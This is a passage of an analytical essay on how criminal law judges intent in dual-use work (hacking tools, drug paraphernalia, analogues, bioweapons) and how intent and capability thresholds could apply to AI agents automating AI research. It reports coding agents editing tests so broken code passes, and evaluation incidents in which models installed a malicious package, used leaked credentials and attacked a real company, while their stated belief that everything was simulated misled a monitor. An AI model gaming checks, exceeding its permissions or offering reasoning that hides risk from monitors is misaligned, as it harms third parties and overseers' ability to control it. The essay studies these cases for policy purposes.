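The white paper also describes section 202c as applying regardless of motivation. That is hard to reconcile with the 2009 decision, which cleared the testing company because it was not preparing a crime. The society's complaint about section 202a is stronger. Even so, people can be afraid to rely on a legal defence that works in court. In an August 2026 entry on its lobbying, *Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts* (Lobbyregister, 2026), the society says that researchers find it very challenging to show that their actions are legitimate.

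A draft law from Germany's justice ministry (BMJ 2024) aimed to separate security research clearly from conduct that deserves punishment. The minister, Marco Buschmann, wanted to leave section 202c alone because he thought ethical hackers lacked the required intent. The Chaos Computer Club said this was not enough. Parliament never passed the draft, and Rudl (2026) reported in August, in *Raus aus der Grauzone*, that the current government's promise of reform was still only a vague statement of intent. Even so, reform has broad support. Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office, told newspapers that someone who reports a software problem should be thanked and not prosecuted (heise online, *Hacker Paragraph*).

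The Informatics Society wants the reporter's intention to become a central criterion, and wants the law to punish people for using hacking tools to commit forbidden acts instead of for producing the tools. heise online's *Civil society exerts pressure to curb hacking penalties* reports that the society also asked for clearer criteria and a simpler way to prove honest intentions. Rudl notes that the society regards Poland's law as the most liberal in Europe because it expressly exempts people who act solely to secure systems. But every intruder who gets caught could claim to have been doing research, so what the person did after finding the flaw would be useful evidence. Someone who told the manufacturer promptly and copied no data would be much more believable than someone who stayed silent for six months and kept the customer files.

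### Selling things that customers misuse

Purpose is a poor test for a shop because a seller may not care what customers do with the goods. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994). Lana Acty's company ran an Iowa shop that sold pipes, bongs and substances for diluting drugs, and advertised "Coke Kits" and "Free Base Kits". A federal law banned schemes to sell drug paraphernalia by mail or other interstate means, and defined paraphernalia as items "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs.

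Acty argued that "primarily intended" referred to the seller's own intention. The court disagreed and read both "primarily intended" and "designed for use" objectively. An item's features determine whether it is "designed for use" with drugs. A bong qualifies because its only other uses are contrived, such as holding flowers. An item is "primarily intended" for use with drugs if customers in general are likely to use it that way. Instructions, advertising and the way a shop displays an item can help show this, so the same razor blades might count as paraphernalia in some shops but not in others.

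In Posters 'N' Things v. United States (1994), the Supreme Court held that the federal drug paraphernalia statute required knowledge, although it didn't contain the word "knowingly". The government had to prove that the seller knew customers in general were likely to use the items with drugs. It did not have to prove that the seller knew what any particular customer would do or knew the legal definition of paraphernalia. The Court did not require proof that the seller intended the items to be used with drugs, because a seller's purpose is to make money. Under that test, a seller could have escaped conviction by showing that she was indifferent to what happened after the sale.

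The Dutch judges reached a similar result when they convicted van Anraat, who sold chemicals only for profit. Applied to software, the American approach would make it hard for someone who sells ready-made break-in kits to claim indifference to how buyers use them. It would work less well for a network scanner, because neither its design nor its typical customer clearly suggests a criminal use. The American court conceded that scales, razor blades and mirrors might raise more serious questions of vagueness, but it left those questions for another case because Acty's shop plainly specialised in drug equipment.

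Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but thought that a seller's intention could also be enough by itself to make an item drug paraphernalia. He would have applied the term to a drinking straw if the shopkeeper who sold it taught the customer to take drugs with it. The majority replied that a customer's remark about paper clips doesn't turn the whole box into contraband. Scalia's approach would catch more guilty sellers of ordinary goods, but it would give honest sellers a less clear idea of what they may stock.

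### "Not for human consumption"

Drug lists have the same weakness as chemical lists, because a chemist can slightly alter a banned molecule and sell the new one. Congress responded in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. An analogue has a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug on one of the two strictest federal lists, and it has a similar effect on the nervous system or the seller claims it does. The law treats an analogue like a drug on the strictest list, Schedule I, but only "to the extent intended for human consumption".

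That condition exempts industrial and laboratory chemicals that happen to resemble drugs. Sellers soon tried to claim this exemption by printing "not for human consumption" on their packets. Stephen McFadden supplied powders known as "bath salts" to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, often with that label. Some packets also stated that they contained no analogues of a list of controlled drugs. Yet he sold products called "Speed" and "The New Up", and compared them to cocaine and crystal meth. The store paid him $15 a gram and charged its customers up to $70.

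The jury convicted him on all nine counts despite the label. A label like this can even help the prosecution, because someone who copies a phrase from a drug statute has probably heard of the statute. The label is more useful to a seller who never describes the effects and leaves customers to learn about them from each other.

The trial judge told the jury that McFadden had to intend people to consume the powder, but did not fully explain what McFadden had to know about it. The U.S. Supreme Court set aside the appeal court's judgment and told that court to decide whether the mistake had affected the convictions, which it had not yet considered. Prosecutors can prove knowledge by showing either that the seller knew the substance was controlled, even if the seller didn't know which substance it was, or that the seller knew the features that made it an analogue, even if the seller didn't know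 the law.

Chief Justice John Roberts doubted that knowing a drug's identity should always be enough. He pointed out that dextromethorphan and hydrocodone are both cough suppressants that people also take for pleasure, and asked readers which one is controlled. (It is hydrocodone.)

Analogue cases are slow because experts may have to argue about chemical similarity for each new molecule before the court considers what the seller knew. For the fentanyl family of opioids, the Drug Enforcement Administration replaced the similarity test with a definition based on chemical structure. This began as a temporary measure in 2018, and the HALT Fentanyl Act made it permanent in July 2025. The definition covers any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of structural change, unless the law already lists or exempts it. A prosecutor no longer has to prove substantial similarity,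 a drug-like effect or an intention that people consume the substance, but must still prove that the seller knew it was a controlled substance, in the sense *McFadden* describes.

The structural definition comes close to a capability test, but a drug's structure is only a rough guide to what it does. Critics of the 2025 law, including many scientists, objected that it puts substances on the strictest list before anyone has tested them. Some might be harmless, and others might block opioids and help treat overdoses. Researchers need special registration and secure storage to study Schedule I drugs, which discourages them from doing the tests. The act simplified the process for some researchers, particularly those with federal support, so the objection is weaker than it was under the temporary rule. It remains strongest for small laboratories that want to screen many unfamiliar molecules.

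The definition did not end evasion either. Nitazenes, another family of powerful synthetic opioids, fall outside it because they have a different structure, so the government has had to list them separately.

### Pathogens without a peaceful explanation

Federal law on biological weapons sets out two offences in 18 U.S.C. 175. Subsection (a) makes it a crime to knowingly develop, make, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin "for use as a weapon", with a maximum sentence of life in prison. It also covers attempts, threats and conspiracies, so police don't have to wait for an attack, but prosecutors still have to prove what the person wanted the agent for.

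Congress added subsection (b) in the Patriot Act of 2001. It punishes anyone who knowingly possesses an agent of a type or in a quantity that isn't reasonably justified by a protective, "bona fide research" or other peaceful purpose. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Congress adapted the purpose test in the Biological Weapons Convention to apply to individuals, much as it did with chemical weapons before *Bond*.

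Suppose the police find a flask of purified ricin, a poison from castor beans, in a man's garage. If they also find a letter threatening to kill a judge, prosecutors can use subsection (a). Without the letter, they can still use subsection (b) if he has no plausible reason to own the ricin. They must prove that he knew he had it, but they can use the amount, the equipment and his work to argue that it wasn't justified. A toxicologist with the same flask could offer a research plan and laboratory records as justification.

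The sentence is lower because prosecutors have less to prove. Possession without an innocent explanation is worrying, but it is weaker evidence of an attack than a threat or a plan. Subsection (b) also exempts agents in their natural environment, so a gardener doesn't need to justify growing a castor plant.

The approach can still burden harmless people whose work looks odd, because officials used to university laboratories may not recognise its peaceful purpose. In 2004 federal agents investigated Steve Kurtz, an artist in Buffalo, New York, who kept bacteria and laboratory equipment at home for exhibitions about biotechnology. Subpoenas cited section 175, but the grand jury charged him with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, which were of kinds that schools and universities commonly use. A judge dismissed the charges in 2008.

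### Why courts insist on fault

Legislators can make prosecution easier by dropping the requirement to prove a mental state, and they do this for some minor offences. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, a state law based on the *Model Penal Code*, allows punishment without fault for "violations" but requires one of the four mental states for murder, felonies and misdemeanours.

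For serious crimes, American judges often read a mental state into a statute that doesn't mention one. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law against transporting illegal sexual films. Read literally, the law might have covered a courier who delivered a box marked "film" without knowing what was on it. The justices refused to assume that Congress wanted this. A courier who carries a mislabelled drum of thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor, is in much the same position.

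Punishment also carries a public judgement that the person did wrong. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* quotes a warning that weak standards of proof would dilute the "moral force of the criminal law". If courts imprisoned researchers for honest accidents, a conviction would be weaker evidence that someone was dangerous, and researchers would have good reason to leave risky but useful fields.

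A fault requirement also makes broadly worded laws less threatening to honest people. In both *Posters 'N' Things* and *McFadden*, the justices said that requiring knowledge reduces vagueness concerns. Scientists who aren't sure what the law forbids are safer if prosecutors must prove they knew the facts that made their work illegal.

The same requirement makes criminal law slow and expensive as a safeguard. Prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what someone knew, usually with evidence from messages, sales and witnesses. In *Posters 'N' Things*, officers searched the premises in March 1990 and the Supreme Court ruled in 1994. Investigators began looking at the Charlottesville video store in 2011, after it had been buying from McFadden for months. The case was still unfinished four years later, when the Supreme Court sent it back to the appeal court.

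Defenders of criminal law can answer that the threat of prison can deter people before any crime takes place, and that offences of preparation let the police step in early. This answer is most convincing for a seller who weighs profit against risk, and much less convincing for someone who expects never to get caught or is willing to die in an attack. Fear of punishment also does little to prevent accidents that a careful scientist doesn't foresee, because the law rightly requires fault and such a scientist is not criminally liable.

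## Whose purpose counts when an AI system does AI research

A court trying a human defendant considers one person's intent. When an AI agent chooses and runs experiments, the company, the employee instructing the agent and the agent itself may each have a different aim, and someone else may later use the result for another purpose.

### Four purposes in one project

Coding agents sometimes cheat, for example by editing a test so that a broken program passes when they were asked to repair the program. Suppose a company starts a safety project to build a grader, a model that detects this kind of cheating. Suppose also that a law forbids work intended to make AI systems better at AI research.

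| Where a purpose might be found | What it is in this project | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The company's stated aim | To catch cheating | Announcements and budgets |
| The user's instruction | To make the grader more accurate on 5,000 sample solutions | The prompt |
| The agent's working goal | A higher accuracy score, perhaps by a shortcut | Logs, visible reasoning and reruns |
| The later use of the result | To reward a new model for solving machine-learning problems honestly, which makes it a better AI researcher | Another team's training records |

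Only the later use is forbidden, and nobody on the grader project planned it. The second team did, but if the work is divided up, there may be nobody who intends that use. Suppose a manager asks a planning agent to "improve our coding products". The planning agent has one agent collect machine-learning problems, another connect the grader to the training system, a third repair crashed runs, and a fourth keep whichever version scores best on a broad set of programming tests. Engineers approve the individual steps. The company ends up with an AI system that is much better at AI research, although no person or agent set out to build one.

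A manager who splits up a project to get around the law still has the forbidden purpose, and messages may prove it. A manager who only suspects where the work is heading is harder to prosecute because, as Just Security explains, the law typically requires a more culpable mental state for people who are a step removed from a crime.

In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan points out that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers with legal personality have all acted through human officeholders. Courts could question, prosecute or replace those people. But an AI agent can act without legal status, and sometimes without any identifiable person responsible for it.

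### Judging the people behind the agent

One answer is to stop looking for the agent's intention. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way people do, so a law that requires intent might shield the people who use them from liability. They recommend two methods that courts already apply to people and companies. The first is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second is to require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and deploy it, even where a human who did the same thing would be liable only if they acted recklessly, knowingly or purposely. A company could not then lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with an agent.

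Ayres and Balkin think the usual reasons for examining a defendant's actual state of mind don't apply to software. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the U.S. Supreme Court required proof that the speaker understood the fear he was causing, partly because people who worry about prosecution may avoid lawful speech too. A program has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear.

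But the penalties fall on people and can deter researchers from useful work. Ayres and Balkin apply their approach to defamation and copyright, where the usual remedy is money. Imprisoning a researcher for failing to foresee an agent's discovery would be much harsher. The approach therefore suits fines, damages and licence conditions better than serious crimes.

Under this standard, a developer that wants deniability would gain nothing from never mentioning AI research in its prompts, because a regulator would ask whether a careful company would have expected the grader to become a training tool. The answer is probably yes, because developers already use models to judge other models' work for both safety training and ordinary training. The developer's best defence would be that nobody could have predicted the result, which is sometimes true of research. It could also spread the work across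 several firms. Ayres and Balkin would give each firm a duty that depends on its role, so one that supplied only the grader might owe very little.

Some offences require intent. In spoofing, for example, a trader tries to mislead the market by placing orders they plan to cancel. The orders look ordinary but are illegal because of that plan. If a program places them and has no intention that the law recognises, there may be no offence to attribute to its owner. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a set of factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person.

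### Definitions of intention that can be tested

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to test for it in software. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, start with this definition:

An agent intended outcome *o* when it took action *a* if some alternative *a′* would have suited it equally well had *a′* also been certain to produce *o*.

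Their worked case is a man named Bob who burns down his garage to collect the insurance. He knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If Bob were guaranteed the insurance money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car. (A fuller version of the definition covers people who act for several reasons, none of them enough alone.)

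A tester can apply this definition by observing only the agent's behaviour. The tester guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent then acts differently. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to make a user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple.

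The same test could be run on the agent improving the grader. If it stops when told that the accuracy target has already been met, it intended to reach the target. If it continues when told that the company will get a better AI researcher regardless, it did not intend that result. This finding would suit a developer who wants deniability, because giving the agent a narrow goal makes the forbidden result a side effect.

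Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, closes part of this gap with the legal idea of oblique intent, which covers side effects that the agent considers almost certain. He uses the example of someone who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect insurance on the aircraft. Let *p* be the probability that it explodes:

P(passengers die | bomb planted) = *p*

P(passengers die | plane destroyed) = 1

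If *p* is low, deaths are not an almost certain result of planting the bomb, but the bomber still obliquely intends them because they are almost certain if the plan succeeds. This is true even if the bomb is a dud, because intent depends on the bomber's own estimate when planting it. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton warns that under narrower definitions, unacceptable outcomes can count as unintended side effects.

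Under Ashton's definition, an agent obliquely intends to create a better AI researcher if it believes that an accurate grader will almost certainly lead to one. The developer's obvious response is to withhold the grader's purpose from the agent. Both definitions depend on what the agent believes, and the developer controls much of what the agent is told.

Finding out what an agent believes is also difficult. In another test, Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the user added, "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, the added sentence alerted it to the text's subject. The test is meant to change only the outcome, but it can also change the information the model has or which of its goals takes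 priority.

Courts have sometimes looked instead at what a human knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which Ashton discusses, a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to make sales at about 250 times the going rate. The program was deterministic (the same input always gave the same output), so the Singapore Court of Appeal examined what the programmer had known when he set the price, nine months before the sales. The evidence did not show that he knew only a mistaken trader would accept that price, and the court rejected the exchange's argument that the trades were void. A programmer's knowledge is a much weaker guide to an agent that learns and makes its own plans.

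### Agents that refuse unlawful work

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey the laws that apply to people. An agent built this way would refuse a task that would be illegal for a human to do. Refusing could prevent harm without anyone having to prove intent afterwards, and the refused request would leave evidence of what the user wanted.

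Relying on an AI agent to refuse illegal work is most effective when the task itself is plainly illegal, such as breaking into a rival's servers. Collecting problems or repairing a crashed training run is lawful in itself, so if the law depends on the purpose of the research, the agent has little to check except the purpose it has been given. A developer who wants deniability can split the project into such tasks and leave out the context. The agent could insist on knowing what the whole project is for, but it would then be relying on the developer's answer, much as a chemical seller relies on a buyer's.

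### Instructions, logs and visible reasoning

As evidence, an agent's instructions have the same strengths and weaknesses as an exporter's development records. Logs of the agent's commands are harder to fabricate, but they show what the agent did more clearly than why it did it.

Visible reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working through a problem. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, saw it as an opportunity to watch for "the intent to misbehave", but warned that it might be fragile. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what frontier models are doing. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems nobody can monitor are a legal problem as well as a technical one, because they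 undermine accountability.

### The simulation that was real

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, on a fictional company's computer. Each prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

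In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to get into a security company's database. In its visible reasoning, the model generally described the internet as simulated.

Anthropic at first largely accepted that explanation. Its July account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In September the company said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's statements.

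Several experiments cast doubt on the model's explanation. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The investigators also reran the incident from just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at roughly 45%. It abandoned its original route to PyPI only when told outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

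A prosecutor would struggle to prove knowledge on this evidence. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and its tools for interpreting the model's internal activity gave only weak hints of hidden doubts. Recklessness fits better, because it requires awareness of a substantial risk rather than certainty. But the verdict could depend on which moment a court examined. When investigators paused the record shortly after the model committed to the upload and asked about real-world effects, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged them, but almost none did by the time it published the package. A jury would probably have little sympathy for a person who had talked himself out of a doubt in this way.

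Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. When questioned later, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but 75% of the time it also said that it had permission. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed its behaviour. A notice denying access cut the share of reruns in which it engaged with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. When asked who had given permission, it always conceded that its actions were not permitted, but it had hardly ever raised the question itself. A human tester who did this would look careless or reckless about permission, but not wilfully blind, because the model took no deliberate step to avoid learning the answer.

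Visible reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that looks for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the investigators removed that reasoning. The model's claim that everything was simulated had much the same effect as a false label on a drum of chemicals, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

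These results come from Anthropic's own investigation, which relied heavily on AI graders. The company has given the evaluation group METR access for an independent investigation. But Ayres and Balkin's approach doesn't require anyone to settle what the models believed. The prompts didn't specify which systems were in scope, and nobody had made sure that the test environment was cut off from the internet. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. A test based on the agent's beliefs would be easier to abuse, because a developer could tell an agent that real systems were simulated and then cite the agent's innocent reasoning.

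The assessment also shows why companies may not want agents that give up easily. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when a legitimate barrier made a task impossible. There was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazier, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that version. It now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. A developer of law-following agents would face similar pressure, because customers notice unnecessary refusals more readily than they notice that an agent has avoided a crime.

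### Safety research as a protected purpose

A law restricting AI research could exempt safety research, as the chemical weapons treaty exempts work on protection against toxic chemicals. Such an exemption would be reasonable only if people could tell safety research from work that makes models more capable.

*Safetywashing* (2024), an early attempt to measure the difference between safety and capability, compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general knowledge and reasoning, and with the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety scores were highly correlated with both, so the benchmarks were partly measuring capability. A company could therefore build a more capable model and use its higher safety scores to present ordinary progress as safety work, which the paper called "safetywashing". It proposed limiting the term "AI safety" to research goals that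 are "empirically separable" from general advances in capability.

A correlation across models doesn't mean that the two kinds of work are inseparable. Larger models might do better on both kinds of test because they are larger. Changing only part of one model's training is more informative, and Anthropic did this after the incidents. It took a version of Mythos 5 partway through training and continued training it with a wider range of exercises on appropriate boundaries. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released version, trained without the extra exercises, averaged about 4.1. A regulator would also want capability scores for both versions, but the comparison shows that targeted training can improve a safety property in a way that general progress alone does not explain.

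The clearest case for the distinction comes from properties that get worse as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better are also better at reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning can also give models more control over what their visible reasoning contains. The researchers consider these measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. A project that keeps a more capable model's reasoning readable would work against this trend, so it would be hard to dismiss as relabeled capability research.

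The distinction is weaker for results that other people can reuse. The grader detects cheating, but it also helps train a better AI researcher. Safety researchers also sometimes create the danger they want to study. Anthropic's *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* showed that bad habits learned from flawed training tasks can develop into serious misalignment. Such research resembles a defence laboratory's work with nerve agents, because its product would be alarming if someone else had it.

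If the exemption depended only on a stated purpose, a developer who wanted deniability would call every project safety research. An AI regulator could borrow the chemical treaty's check on types and quantities by asking a company to name the safety property it wants to improve, then checking whether the computing power and experiments suit that aim. A company that spent a hundred times as much on training new models with its grader as on catching cheats would have to explain why. This check would be less useful for a small project with a large effect, since a few cheap experiments may be enough to find a better training method.

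## Rules that turn on what AI can do in AI research

A developer can split up a project so that nobody working on it has the forbidden purpose, and can label much of the remaining work safety research. Lawmakers could get around both tactics by regulating any system that is good enough at AI research, regardless of the developer's purpose. This would require measuring research ability, which is much harder than measuring the speed of a chip. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

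### Measuring a research agent

OpenAI estimates how often coding agents complete, without human help, the everyday tasks its researchers give them, and groups the tasks by how long a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the November figures. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. From August to mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running finished models.

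For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded and left out the uncertain cases. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. The November figures count only unaided successes.

The company cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the increase since March isn't purely an increase in ability. This effect can be large. If half of a team's requests were for monitoring and half for serving code, agents with the success rates above would complete 52% of them. If monitoring rose to three-quarters of requests, the same agents would complete 65.5%.

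In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested invention instead of routine work. It asked two models to develop a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the problem. They already knew about the human method, so their scores partly reflect memory. A test like this needs a new human discovery each time, and the supply of those is limited.

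*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures judgement about which experiments to run. To separate this judgement from coding skill, the study had each model design the experiments and draw the conclusions for eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts, and the efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

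These results are compatible, because a model can choose experiments well on a defined task and still fail to invent an important new method. Which result a regulator should care about depends on what drives AI progress. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that much AI research amounts to software engineering. If so, OpenAI's success rates are the most relevant evidence. If progress depends on rare inventions, Epoch AI's test is a better guide, and the models tested were still far from replacing the inventors.

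### One threshold, uneven results

Suppose a law applied to any AI system that could do half of AI research unaided. OpenAI's agents would pass that threshold for monitoring but fall well below it for serving code. If one strong skill were enough, the law would already cover them. If they had to reach 50% at every skill, they could automate most of a laboratory's work and stay exempt because of one weak skill. Averaging across tasks would avoid both extremes, but the result would depend on the mix of tasks, which the company controls.

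Weighting the tasks by importance would help. Epoch AI has published a first list of more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how automated each one is from 0 to 5. But the weights would change as automation advances, because whatever agents can't do becomes the bottleneck and takes up more of researchers' time.

Weak testing also understates what a model can do. A low score reflects only what the testers managed to get out of the model, and a company can get more by spending more. In October, a researcher at the 90th percentile at OpenAI used agents worth $23,000 a day at list prices, far more than most outside testers could afford. Outsiders also rarely have access to a company's unreleased models. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could spend little on testing its model, without falsifying anything.

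Self-assessments by both AI models and the employees who use them are unreliable. The models in Epoch AI's test overstated their results in their write-ups, and employees' estimates of how much AI helps them vary widely. In a hypothetical survey at OpenAI, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep its coding agents. Taken literally, that means six people with agents are worth about ten without them, a gain of roughly 1.7 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, cites informal reports from Anthropic employees of a twelvefold gain. The companies and questions were different, but the agents are unlikely to have been seven times as useful at one company as at the other.

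### What the companies have promised

The leading developers have written their own thresholds for automated AI research. OpenAI set its thresholds in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind revised its own in its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in July 2026, and Cotra describes its threshold as having two parts.

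| Company | Threshold | Main evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capabilities advance twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause | An internal capability index, and a judgement about the cause | A voluntary policy that works largely through risk reports, some with outside review |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant would have in 2024 | A comparison with human help | Stronger security |
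| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Tests of the agent, or release dates and model quality | Stop further development until suitable safeguards exist |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than before | The observed rate of progress | Stronger security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
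| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | A comparison with whole teams | The same, with stricter security |

Several of these rules are not strictly capability tests, because they depend on how fast the company has progressed. In that respect they resemble the biology policy, which uses the word "achieves". A rate of progress is harder to fake than a benchmark score, and it reflects bottlenecks that a benchmark would miss. But a company can measure it only after the acceleration has begun. OpenAI's "Critical" level partly avoids this problem by also testing the agent itself, although the framework gives no score that would count as superhuman.

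All three companies can also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 in February to version 3.4 in July. Some changes made it stricter. According to Anthropic's version history, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a company whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or otherwise ignore it. He also expects companies to act on an obviously dangerous model that technically falls short of the threshold. He would still prefer them to honour a threshold when they think the case "should not count", since otherwise it isn't much of a commitment.

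### How fast is twice as fast?

Anthropic's threshold has already produced a dispute. In August 2026 the company reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, the evaluation group, calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

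METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. Its staff studied internal performance data, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

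The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, whereas the unreleased models make a continuing acceleration much clearer. A regulator without access to the unreleased models might therefore reach the wrong conclusion from accurate data.

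Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic said in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It said this in its filing for a stock market listing, where misleading investors can bring legal liability, so the statement may be more reliable than a claim in a voluntary report.

A law that copied the phrase "twice as fast" would also have to specify what had doubled. Cotra treats a model's overall capability as the product of training compute and a "compute multiplier", which represents better algorithms:

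effective compute = compute multiplier × training compute

Because training compute is multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, their growth rates add up. Suppose each used to grow at one unit a year, for a total of two. If training compute keeps growing at that rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast, at three units a year, to double the total to four.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress depends on the square root of labour:

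required increase in labour = (increase in algorithmic speed)²

Tripling the speed therefore takes nine times as much effective labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speedup, which gives a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find.

By the same formulas, a rule that applied when AI doubled researchers' effective labour would take effect much earlier. At that point, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would be only about 20% faster. These figures depend on a very simple model, but they show how two drafters could both write "twice as fast" and produce rules that apply at very different times.

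### Relying on a company's risk report

Anthropic's report shows the difficulty of letting a company decide whether it has crossed its own threshold. METR (2026) had already judged that the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR considered the staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, which is roughly what METR later found.

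By August 2026, Anthropic's models were scoring at the ceiling of the company's best task-based tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's review of the company's report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, contrary to Anthropic's conclusion.

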